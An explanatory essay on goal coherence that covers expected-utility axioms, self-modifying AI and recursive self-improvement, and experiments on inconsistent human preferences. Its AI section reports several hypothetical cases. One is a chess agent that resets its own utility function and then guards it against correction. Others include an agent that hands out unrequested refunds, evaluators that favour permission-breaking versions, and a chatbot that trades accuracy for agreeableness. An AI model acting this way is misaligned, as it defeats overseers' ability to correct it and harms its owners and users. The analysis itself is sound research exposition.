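# Goal coherence in humans and in self-modifying AI

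## What it means for goals to be coherent

Goal coherence is the degree to which an agent's goals are consistent with one another. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on its goals, such as a person, a firm, or an AI system. AI researchers care about goal coherence because many forecasts assume that advanced AI will consistently pursue one goal, and people clearly don't behave that way.

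Suppose Ruth wants to save money, eat well and please a visiting friend this evening. She can make soup at home, go to a burger bar or go to a fish restaurant. Soup is cheapest, then burgers, then fish. The fish is the best food, then the soup, then the burgers. Her friend would enjoy burgers most, then fish, then soup.

She wants to please her friend for its own sake, which makes it a final goal. Saving money is an instrumental goal, because it is a means to something else, covering next year's rent. (*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the same distinction but calls final goals "terminal".) Eating well could be either, depending on whether she enjoys good food or only worries about her health. If her landlord cuts the rent, she will care less about saving, but her final goals will stay the same. They would change if she stopped caring about her friend.

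Goals alone do not settle where she eats. For that she needs preferences, meaning judgements that one option is better than another. Suppose she scores each dinner from 0 to 10 on each goal and counts her friend's pleasure twice:

| | Money | Food | Friend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 10 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| Burgers | 6 | 0 | 10 | 26 |
| Fish | 0 | 10 | 6 | 22 |

If her preferences follow the last column, that column works as a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers options with a higher expected number. Her goals still conflict, and she may feel uneasy about the burgers, but her preferences are coherent in the sense that one utility function can represent them. An agent's goals can therefore conflict without being incoherent, as long as the agent trades them off consistently.

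### The four axioms and the theorem

Few people keep such a table. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences behave as if there were one. Their options are lotteries: {pA, (1−p)B} yields A with probability p and B otherwise. A ≼ B means that the agent finds B at least as good as A, A ≺ B that it strictly prefers B, and A ∼ B that it is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four axioms, given here with independence in a slightly stronger form:

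- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A. The agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A ≼ B if and only if {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}. Mixing the same third option into both sides changes nothing.
- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, then for some p, {pA, (1−p)C} ∼ B. Some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle option.

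The theorem says that preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent can be represented as maximising expected utility. That is, there is a function u such that A ≼ B exactly when EU(A) ≤ EU(B), where the expected utility EU of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability. (The theorem assumes a finite set of outcomes and preferences over every mixture of them.)

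The gambles also fix the relative distances between the numbers. If soup is 0 and burgers are 1, and Ruth is indifferent between fish for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of burgers and a 40% chance of soup, then fish is 0.6. Multiplying these numbers by ten and adding 16 gives her totals of 16, 22 and 26, which carry the same information. Any such rescaling represents her preferences equally well, so it makes no sense to ask how much utility a dinner has in absolute terms, or whether Ruth's 0.6 is more than her friend's.

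All of this concerns representation. Nothing in the theorem requires that Ruth calculate u, or that u exist anywhere in her brain.

Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires the axioms. Completeness would require an agent to be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a preference is just whatever the agent would pick, the axiom holds trivially, since the agent has to pick something. If a preference is a judgement, the agent may have none, and may still have none after someone slightly improves one of the options. Such a lack of preference is called a preferential gap. Continuity looks wrong to people who say they would accept no chance of death for $10, but the same people will risk crossing a road to pick up a $10 bill. The economist Maurice Allais devised pairs of lotteries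 on which many people violate independence without seeming irrational.

Now suppose Ruth has no scores. She compares dinners two at a time and takes whichever wins on more of her three goals. Soup beats burgers on money and food. Burgers beat fish on money and on her friend's pleasure. Fish beats soup on food and on her friend's pleasure. Each verdict is sensible, and together they form a cycle. A utility function for it would need

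u(soup) > u(burgers) > u(fish) > u(soup),

which makes u(soup) greater than itself. No numbers can do that.

Even two goals, such as prestige and pay, can produce preferences that form a cycle. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, an academic prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate post at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant post at $6,000, because each higher rank costs her only a little pay. But she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays a lot more. An agent with preferences like these is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with a sure loss.

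Calling an agent's preferences coherent tells us something about the agent only once we have settled which outcomes count as the same. If Ruth may treat "soup when I could have had fish" and "soup when I could have had burgers" as different outcomes, her preferences no longer form a cycle. With enough distinctions like this, any behaviour can be made to look coherent. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that for any rule of action, one can write down a utility function that gives maximum utility to following that rule. Even an agent that twitches on the floor could then be described as maximising the utility of twitching.

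### Four things called coherence

Writers on AI also use "coherence" for properties that the theorem does not cover. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, asked scientists he knew to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. The five who ranked them by intelligence largely agreed, but the six who ranked them by coherence produced wildly different lists. His question combined how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, how self-consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids undermining itself. He suspected that the raters had understood the question differently, which seems right, because an entity can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

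Coherence can also mean that an agent's parts work toward one purpose, which is separate from the consistency of preferences defined above. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes two people who keep taking turns driving a car and want to go to different places. Each may have fully consistent preferences, but the car gets less far in either direction than it would if only one of them drove. A part of an agent that can be described as having its own preferences, as each driver can, is called a subagent.

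Coherence can also mean doing the same thing on repeated runs. This is the sense that Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure in language models. They put the same task to the same model many times and split its error into two parts, bias (how far its average answer lies from the right one) and variance (how much its answers scatter around that average):

error = bias² + variance.

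Error incoherence is the variance divided by the error, each summed over all questions. At 0, the model never departs from its average behaviour, so it makes the same errors every time. At 1, all of its errors are inconsistent.

A low error incoherence score doesn't show that a system has a goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that, by this definition, a rock is extremely coherent, and so is a broken model that gives the same answer to every question. A high score doesn't mean erratic behaviour overall, either. The critique gives the example of a hypothetical model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth, which hardly ever errs but has an error incoherence of almost 1. This is more a consequence of measuring variance's share of the error than a flaw in the arithmetic. Hägele and colleagues note that a model's total error can fall while its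 error incoherence rises.

Finally, coherence can mean that goals last over time. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) uses the term "goal persistence" for a system's ability to keep its objectives, and their order of priority, despite disturbances in a conversation, until it completes or revises them or they expire. A chatbot fails the test if it is supposed to give accurate information but sacrifices accuracy to be pleasant once a user says that vaccines cause autism. A system can still pass if it changes its goals for a reason, because the definition allows for revision.

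A system can easily have one of these properties without the others. A program that always takes soup over burgers, burgers over fish and fish over soup behaves identically on every run, but it has no utility function because its preferences are circular. A chess program that chooses at random among the moves it rates equally good plays a different game each time, though every part of it serves winning. It looks erratic if it is scored on its moves, but may not if it is scored on its results. A company that rotates three chief executives with different aims can have consistent preferences in any given week, yet expand into textiles under one executive and cut everything outside the core business under the next. And Ruth may hold her three final goals unchanged for forty years while going round her cycle every Friday.

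The forecast that an AI will be single-minded depends on it having consistent preferences, parts that work toward the same goals, and goals that last. A fourth property, consistency across runs, is probably the easiest to measure, but by itself it does little to establish the other three.

### Self-modification and recursive self-improvement

Ruth can change her habits, but she cannot directly edit her priorities. Software may be able to do something close to that. Self-modification is an agent's change to its own code, weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model), instructions or goals. Everitt and colleagues model it by splitting every action into two parts, one that affects the world and one that chooses what the agent will be at the next step. In one version, the agent chooses its next policy, the rule that takes it from everything it has seen so far to an action. In the other,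 it chooses its next utility function, and its behaviour changes accordingly.

Under their definition of self-modification, a program that gets better at a game through a fixed learning rule has not modified itself, because the same policy, which includes the learning rule, governed it throughout, but a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has modified itself.

In one thought experiment about changing a utility function, an agent plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move, and it uses the command to reset its utility function to the constant 1. The agent then rates every outcome as perfect, and its only remaining goal is to keep anyone from changing the function back.

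Recursive self-improvement is a narrower process in which an AI improves itself and the improved version carries out the next improvement. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could help design more capable machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that the process does not require one program rewriting its own code; the loop can run through many AI agents, human researchers and automated tests. A self-modifying agent's successor is the later version of itself, or the new system, that it produces.

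Definitions of self-improvement vary in strictness. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) requires only that a change the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, which the company said in 2026 AI could not yet do. This difference matters for goals because as long as people decide which version to keep, they can influence the successor's goals.

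Some changes to an AI system don't affect its goals. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides what such a system can change into the model, its context (instructions and memory), its tools and its architecture. Editing the instructions is the most direct way for an agent with permission to do so to change its goals, because a language model's instructions often state its task explicitly.

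Memory can change an agent's behavior even when nobody changes its instructions or weights. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent that stores its past cases, learns from them that refunds are linked to good feedback, and starts offering refunds to customers who never asked for one. The refunds lose its owner money whether the agent's final goal changed or it found a bad means to the old one, and it is hard to say which happened.

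New tools mostly change what an agent can do, but they can also make it serve someone else's goals. For example, an agent might adopt code that looks useful but leaks data through a hidden back door.

Unlike the imaginary chess player, a trained language model has no separate line of code that holds its goals, so changing its weights for one purpose may also shift its other goals. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which narrowly targeted training altered a model's behaviour far more broadly. They use the term "intent drift" for successive updates that move an agent's working priorities away from the intended ones. Their example is a research agent that starts to prioritise publishable findings over independent replication.

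The improvement procedure may matter most over many rounds. It includes an evaluator, the test or judge that decides which changes count as better. Even a fixed evaluator can change a system's goals. If it rewards finished tasks and overlooks broken permissions, it will keep selecting versions that break permissions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) therefore separates bounded self-refinement, where a fixed outside evaluator judges each change, from open-ended self-improvement, where the system also rewrites the criteria. It describes the open-ended kind as "divergent in principle" because, without a fixed standard, nothing guarantees that the process will settle.

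Would an AI that rewrites itself again and again nevertheless end up with one consistent, lasting final goal? There are three broad answers.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues, in Everitt and colleagues' summary, that an intelligent agent will want its future versions to pursue its present goal because that makes the goal more likely to be achieved.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function, and that a truly intelligent AI would have to be just as flexible and opportunistic.

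According to AI Impacts, agents with preferences are under some pressure to become more coherent, but this pressure may be weak, and it acts only on agents that can detect their inconsistencies, have reason to mind them and can change their own preferences.

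## How human goals conflict: what experiments found

Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have tested whether people's choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility. They offer someone the same options in different pairs, in different words or on different dates, and check whether a single utility function could produce all the answers. Often none can, but it is harder to tell whether the person has inconsistent preferences, has preferences that change from day to day, or just made a mistake.

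### Cyclic choices

The psychologist Amos Tversky reported cycles like Ruth's in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five lotteries. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each of the next four raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Tversky expected some people to overlook a difference of 1/24 and choose the larger prize when they compared neighbouring lotteries. When they compared the first with the last, they would notice the difference in probability and choose the better chance. They would prefer the first lottery to the second, the second to the third and so on, but the last to the first.

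*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tversky tested this. He gave eighteen students a pretest and kept the eight whose answers leaned toward the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between every pair of lotteries 20 times, and after each session they played one of their chosen lotteries for real money.

People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever lottery they picked more than half the time. By this standard, five of the eight students had significantly circular preferences. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected an error in his statistical test, and only one of the five cases remained significant. Ranyard and colleagues, using a more accurate method, put the number at three.

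Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), object to counting majorities at all. They imagine a student who keeps offering his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. These majorities are circular even though her ranking on any given day is transitive. She always picks the place closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays. Ruth would produce the same pattern if she chose dinner by price one evening, by quality the next and by her friend's pleasure on the third.

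Someone who always chooses from a transitive ranking, even one that varies, has to satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1,

where each P is the probability of that choice. The adviser just passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A second adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices look orderly, but he fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. He ranks B above A at most 10% of the time and C above B at most 10% of the time, so he should pick C over A at most 20% of the time, not 30%.

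Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 data sets that pooled choices across many people. Twelve fell outside the permitted range, but only four of these violations were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. The choices of at least six of Tversky's eight students were also consistent with the permitted range. Most of the evidence for circular preferences is therefore compatible with preferences that are transitive but variable.

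However, the same choices can also fit circular preferences. Ranyard and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to Tversky's data, and both fitted well for four of the eight students. When they compared how strongly the data supported each model, the choices of three of the eight were strong evidence against even preferences that vary but stay transitive. The same was true of about a quarter of participants in four later replications. So some people probably do have circular preferences, at least over lotteries designed to produce them, but they seem to be a minority.

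Variable preferences still count against the idea that a person has one lasting utility function, unless something stable explains the variation. The adviser, for example, has a stable goal of walking less, but an observer who records only the names of the buildings will miss it.

### Choosing and pricing

A second inconsistency appears when people state a preference in two ways. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), asked people to choose between paired bets and later to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest win and the other a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the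 safer one.

Suppose Ruth chooses the safer bet, but would sell it for $4 and the riskier one for $6. If those prices are what the bets are worth to her, then

safer bet ≻ riskier bet ∼ $6 ≻ $4 ∼ safer bet,

and she prefers the safer bet to itself.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding as it applied to economics. In *Economic Theory of Preference and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed ways it might be an artefact, including that the participants had too little at stake and that the experimenters were psychologists. In one of their pairs of bets, the first offered a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1, while the second offered an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. The average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.86 and $3.85.

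People who chose the safer bet priced the riskier one higher 56% of the time without real money at stake, and 70% of the time with it. In both groups, people who chose the riskier bet priced the safer one higher much less often. Carelessness doesn't explain this well, because real money should have made people more careful, and there is no obvious reason for careless answers to lean so heavily in one direction.

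### Reversals over time

People also change their minds as a reward gets closer. Psychologists often describe this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward of amount A after a delay D has the present value

V = A/(1 + kD),

where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 0.1 per day, and someone can have either 100 on a certain date or 150 ten days after it:

| When the person chooses | Value of the 100 | Value of the 150 |
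|---|---|---|
| On the day of the earlier reward | 100 | 75 |
| 10 days before it | 50 | 50 |
| 30 days before it | 25 | 30 |

A month before the 100 is available, she plans to wait for the 150. Ten days before, she is indifferent between the two, and on the day itself, she takes the 100. The amounts and the delay between them stay the same.

This happens because, under the hyperbolic formula, a day's delay cuts a reward's value a lot when the reward is near and very little when it is far off. Impatience alone wouldn't cause it. If each day of delay cut a reward's value by the same 3%, the 150 would always be worth about 1.1 times as much as the 100, and she would stick to her plan.

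Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein found such reversals in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995). As they shortened the delays to both rewards, 34 of 36 participants switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one. But choosing differently at different delays doesn't show that a person changes her mind as time passes. Yoram Halevy tested for that in *Time Consistency* (2015) by asking the same people again at a later date. At least half of them kept to their earlier choices. Of those who didn't, about half had initially shown no special impatience about immediate rewards, so hyperbolic discounting accounts for only some of the changes of mind.

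The basic pattern appears in many countries, not only among American students. *How Time Preferences Differ* (Wang, Rieger and Hens, 2016) reports that university students in all 53 countries surveyed discounted the near future more steeply than the distant future. *The Globalizability of Temporal Discounting* (Ruggeri et al., 2022) reports on tests of 13,629 people in 61 countries for five anomalies, all of which appeared consistently across the sample. In one of the five, which depends on wording, people demand more to put off a reward than they would give up to bring it forward by the same amount of time. These surveys used hypothetical money, so they are better evidence that the pattern is widespread than that people everywhere act on it.

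### Conflict among long-term goals

Researchers can learn little from lotteries and delayed payments about the goals that people spend years on. Robert Emmons and Laura King studied such goals in *Conflict Among Personal Strivings* (1988). They asked small groups of undergraduates to list their strivings, meaning what they were typically trying to do in their everyday lives, and then to rate for each pair whether success at one would help or harm the other. For example, a student's striving to get top marks might conflict with her striving to be available whenever a friend needs her.

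Students with more conflict between their strivings reported more negative moods, depression and physical complaints, and they had visited the campus health centre more often. Conflict also predicted physical complaints a year later. In a second study, Emmons and King sampled the students' thoughts and activities during the day. The students spent more time thinking about strivings that conflicted with their other strivings, but were less likely to act on them.

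Later research supports goal conflict's link with distress better than its link with inaction. *Goal Conflict and Psychological Well-Being* (2017), a meta-analysis by Joelle Gray, Daniel Ozer and Robert Rosenthal, found that people with more goal conflict tend to report more distress and lower well-being. *Interference and Facilitation Among Personal Goals* (2004), by Michaela Riediger and Alexandra Freund, measured separately how much people's goals hindered and helped one another. People whose goals hindered one another more tended to have lower well-being, but their persistence in pursuing their goals depended more on whether the goals helped one another.

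Most of this evidence is correlational and relies on self-reports. Unhappy people may notice more conflict, or take on goals that are harder to combine. As with Ruth's scored dinners, people can also have this kind of conflict and still have coherent preferences.

### Do people fix inconsistencies when they see them?

If people would correct an inconsistency once they noticed it, the inconsistency is better evidence about their attention than about what they want. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people make such corrections. Their 110 participants were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

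Participants first saw six rules, including transitivity and independence, as simple diagrams. For each rule, they decided whether to let it determine their choices. For example, someone who accepted transitivity, and then picked A over B and B over C, would automatically get A over C. Participants then made 33 lottery choices, many taken from earlier studies in which people had violated the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

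Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A", to check whether people would accept any rule they were shown. Participants accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time. But accepting a rule didn't help people follow it. They violated accepted rules 30% of the time and declined rules 24% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

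The table shows what they did about the conflicts. "Irrelevant alternatives" is the rule that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B. The rows don't add up to 100% because some people made other changes.

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
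| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. They suspect that participants left some conflicts unresolved because they were tired. In a version of the experiment where declining a rule cost $1, participants left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved but 65% of their last.

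The average is 47%, but rates differ widely between rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and compared each rule with its opposite, because some people will change their choices to fit any rule they have accepted. Participants clearly revised more often to fit the standard rule than its opposite only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study of 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of violations, and to fit its opposite also in 31%.

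Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. Participants who had violated the rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. That supports the original finding, but most violations of even this simple rule went uncorrected.

The transitivity result may not apply to Tversky's cycles. Bayle and colleagues note that in two of the three transitivity tests, one lottery was clearly better than the others, so violations probably came from inattention and were easy to correct. Tversky designed his lotteries so that none was clearly best, and people may be much less willing to call a cycle among those a mistake.

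Violations of independence are harder to interpret. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may reject the axiom or may not understand how it applies to their choices, and either would explain why they don't revise those choices. They point out that in a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky, people kept violating independence after reading an argument for it, and that recent, larger studies have found the same. This makes oversight an unlikely explanation, though some participants may not have followed the argument.

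Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, gave people more time and more chances to reconsider. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, and presented the same investments in seven formats. For example, a student might see an investment once as two chance events in a row and once as a single set of final odds. The students then saw any cycles in their choices, and pairs of answers that differed only because of the format. They also saw pairs that already agreed, to check whether they would change an answer just because someone asked. The students made 46.0% of the conflicting pairs consistent, but changed only 1.9% of the pairs that agreed.

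Two to four weeks later, 237 of these students repeated the procedure. Between their first answers and the end of the second session, cycles fell from 38.1% to 5.3% of those possible, and inconsistencies between formats fell from 22.4% to 8.4%.

The improvement was less lasting than these figures suggest. The average student went from 1.1 cycles at the start of the first session to 0.1 at the end, but was back to 0.8 at the start of the second. Students seem to have fixed particular answers without becoming much more consistent in how they chose.

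When students revised their answers, they said in 46% of cases that they had made a mistake and in 38% that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both reasons as support for the axioms, but the second could equally mean that students were forming a preference on the spot. Students' final answers in the two sessions agreed slightly more often (72.2%) than their first answers had (68.1%), which is some evidence against this. If they had only been making their answers consistent with each other, they would have had no particular reason to arrive at the same preferences twice.

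One inconsistency did not decline. Some students chose differently at a later stage of an investment depending on whether they had themselves turned down a safe option to get there, and the rate was 13.9% at the start of the study and 14.2% at the end. Perhaps the safe option they gave up still mattered to them, although the one model Benjamin and colleagues tested that assumes this did not predict the direction in which choices changed.

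Students could also refuse to rank the options in a cycle. When they did, 46% said they didn't know which they preferred, and only 15% said the options were equally good. Some may not have tried very hard. But others may have had preferential gaps, in which case their original choices formed a cycle only because they had to pick something in the experiment.

On this evidence, a good share of cycles and format effects are errors, in the sense that people disown them when they see them. People stand by violations of independence much more often after reflection. Reversals over time are harder to classify, because a person makes the conflicting choices at different times and either one could be the mistake.

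Some people will limit their own later choices so that they keep to a plan. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin, 2006) reports an experiment in which a Philippine bank offered customers a savings account they could not draw on until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so its only advantage was the restriction. Of the customers offered the account, 28% accepted. The rest may have seen nothing wrong with changing their minds later, or may have worried about needing the money in an emergency.

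## Why human goals conflict

Someone who locks up her savings expects to want something next month that she doesn't want today. Researchers have several explanations for such conflicts, and they disagree about whether the conflicts are a defect. A better mind might avoid them if they come from mistakes or outdated instincts, but it might still have them if they come from limits that every mind faces or from the nature of what people value.

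### Inherited drives

People inherit separate drives, such as hunger, lust, fear and a wish for status, each of which tended to help their ancestors reproduce in the conditions they lived in. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, but it hasn't given people a single drive to have as many as possible. Men could have far more children by donating sperm, for example, but very few try.

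An animal can't observe how many grandchildren an action will lead to, but it can taste sugar and feel cold. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that it is efficient for genes to specify goals based on what an animal can sense and leave the choice of action open. Humans can also reason through plans with many steps, and can do so to serve interests other than the survival of their genes. For example, a couple who use contraception satisfy an inherited sex drive while preventing the reproduction that caused the drive to spread.

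An animal with separate drives needs some way to settle which comes first. In experiments that The Transmitter describes, hungry mice spent less time than other mice licking an inflamed paw, but they reacted as usual to brief pain from heat or pressure. Those priorities seem sensible, since an animal with a slow-healing injury still has to go out and eat.

Some apparent mistakes may also have been useful. People tend to overestimate how much satisfaction they will get from the results of their choices. Robson and Samuelson (2010) argue that this error may solve an evolutionary problem. Natural selection can favor satisfaction that adjusts to past experience, but a person who foresaw the adjustment might hold back today just to keep her later standards low. Misjudging her future satisfaction reduces that temptation.

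Whether such conflicts are defects depends on whether they are judged by the person's welfare or by reproductive success. A taste for sugar that leads to diabetes is bad for the person, even if it helped her ancestors. Contraception is bad only by the standard of reproductive success, and people have no obvious reason to mind failing that standard.

The evolutionary biologist David Haig studies a different source of conflict, among the genes within one body. Suppose a baby can get extra milk that raises its reproductive prospects by b and lowers those of its mother's next child by c. A gene that the baby inherited from its mother has a one in two chance of also being in the next child, so selection on that gene favours taking the milk if b > c/2. A gene from the father has that chance only if both children have the same father. If the probability of this is p, the condition becomes b > pc/2.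 With b = 4, c = 10 and p = 0.6, selection on genes from the father favours taking the milk (4 > 3), but selection on genes from the mother does not (4 < 5). *Interbirth intervals* applies similar reasoning to the time between births and concludes that selection on an infant's genes favours longer gaps than selection on its mother's genes does.

These differences can matter only if a gene's activity depends on which parent it came from. This effect, called genomic imprinting, is absent in most genes, but biologists know of about 200 places in the genome where it occurs. *The contribution of imprinted genes to neurodevelopmental and neuropsychiatric disorders* points out that silencing a working copy of a gene leaves the body without a backup if the other copy is faulty, so some strong selective pressure must maintain imprinting. Haig's theory is one of two leading explanations for that pressure.

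The theory is less secure as an explanation of conflicting goals. *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict* lists predicted conflicts in sleep, language and social cognition, but opposing genetic effects on a trait don't by themselves give a person two goals. When they do, the conflict is probably a defect from that person's point of view. On this theory, the genetic contest usually stops only when it does intolerable damage to other traits.

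### Several systems in one brain

Even a brain whose genes all had the same interests might produce conflicting actions, because it controls behaviour in several ways. Some responses are close to reflexes. In 1969, David and Harriet Williams lit up a key shortly before giving pigeons food, and the pigeons began to peck at it. They kept pecking even when each peck stopped the food from coming. *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) criticises models that treat this kind of learning as only prediction. For the pigeons, predicting food was enough to trigger pecking.

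Habits are more flexible, but they can outlast their usefulness. In 1982, Christopher Adams reported training rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and then making the pellets nauseating. Rats with little training pressed less afterwards, while rats with a lot of training kept pressing. The evidence for people is weaker. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce this effect of long training in human volunteers.

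Planning avoids such errors by working out what each action would lead to. But it takes time and memory, and errors build up over long chains of steps. A habit takes little computation but is slow to change. An animal with both can do better than an animal with only one, though habit and planning will sometimes favor different actions in the same situation.

Economists have used a similar division to explain problems of self-control. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981), Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin model a person as a planner that cares about consumption in every period and a series of "doers" that each care only about consumption in their own. Without restraint, each doer would spend everything it could. The planner can make spending less enjoyable, for example through guilt, or limit what the doers can spend, for example through a pension plan. The model explains why people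 might want a bank account they can't draw on. It also assumes that the planner is right, although a person may decide at sixty that she saved too much at thirty.

In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), the psychiatrist George Ainslie explains self-control without a planner, as bargaining between a person's present and future selves. The hyperbolic discounter described earlier chooses 100 today over 150 in ten days, but plans to wait when both rewards are a month further off. Suppose she faces this choice every 30 days and expects to do each time whatever she does today. She would rather take the 100 today, but wait in all the later choices. Over ten choices, always waiting is worth 182 to her now and never waiting is worth 181, so she waits.

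Her willingness to wait depends on whether she expects to wait next time, and taking the 100 once gives her less reason to expect that. Ainslie thinks this is why people adopt personal rules, such as never drinking on weekdays, and why a single lapse can do so much harm. The rules would be pointless for someone who discounted at a fixed daily rate, because grouping her choices would never change which option she preferred.

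Ainslie and John Monterosso found in 2003 that rats also waited more often when one choice determined the next three rewards. Rats presumably don't negotiate with their future selves, so this supports explaining the effect by adding up the grouped rewards more than by bargaining. *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems* argues that even a human who groups choices is a single person deciding between incompatible interests, and this seems enough to explain the behaviour.

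Brain scans at first seemed to show the two sides directly. For *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards* (2004), Samuel McClure, David Laibson and colleagues scanned students as they chose between smaller, earlier gift certificates and larger, later ones. Some areas, including the ventral striatum, responded more when one option was available immediately. Others, including parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex, responded at every delay and were more active relative to the first set when students chose to wait. The Harvard Gazette (2004) reported that the two sets of areas appeared to compete for control.

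Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher disputed this in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice* (2007). They used each participant's choices to estimate how much delayed rewards were worth to that person. Activity in the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex rose and fell with those values, even for rewards months away. An area that responded only to immediate rewards shouldn't show this pattern. The immediate rewards in the earlier study may have produced a stronger response simply because the students valued them more.

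Kable and Glimcher's result is evidence against the brain having two separate valuations, but the brain could still have one valuation and a separate means of acting on it. Bernd Figner, Daria Knoch and colleagues reported evidence for this in 2010. When they disrupted the left lateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses, people chose immediate rewards more often but did not rate the rewards differently. If that is right, some failures of self-control are failures to act on a preference, and provide little evidence about whether the person's preferences conflict. Ross (2012) argues more generally that a modular brain is compatible with treating the person as a single economic agent.

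### Conflict as good design

Selection doesn't necessarily remove conflict inside a brain, though such conflict looks wasteful. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analysed decision-making structures mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible system can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with one another, even when the whole system has a single purpose. Unlike Haig's theory, this doesn't require genes with different interests, so selection acting only on the whole animal can still produce conflicting parts.

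A simple case shows how limits could make goals conflict. Suppose an animal has five needs and can distinguish ten levels of each. A complete list of what to do would have 100,000 entries, one for each combination. Five separate parts that each track one need would handle only 50 levels in total, plus a rule for combining their outputs. The hunger part will push toward leaving the nest even when a predator is outside, and the danger part will push toward staying even when the animal is starving. Either part alone would be disastrous, but together they may do nearly as well as the full list.

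Livnat and Pippenger showed that an optimal system can have parts with opposed aims. Finding such parts in the human brain is therefore not enough to show that it is badly designed, though their result doesn't show that the brain is optimal.

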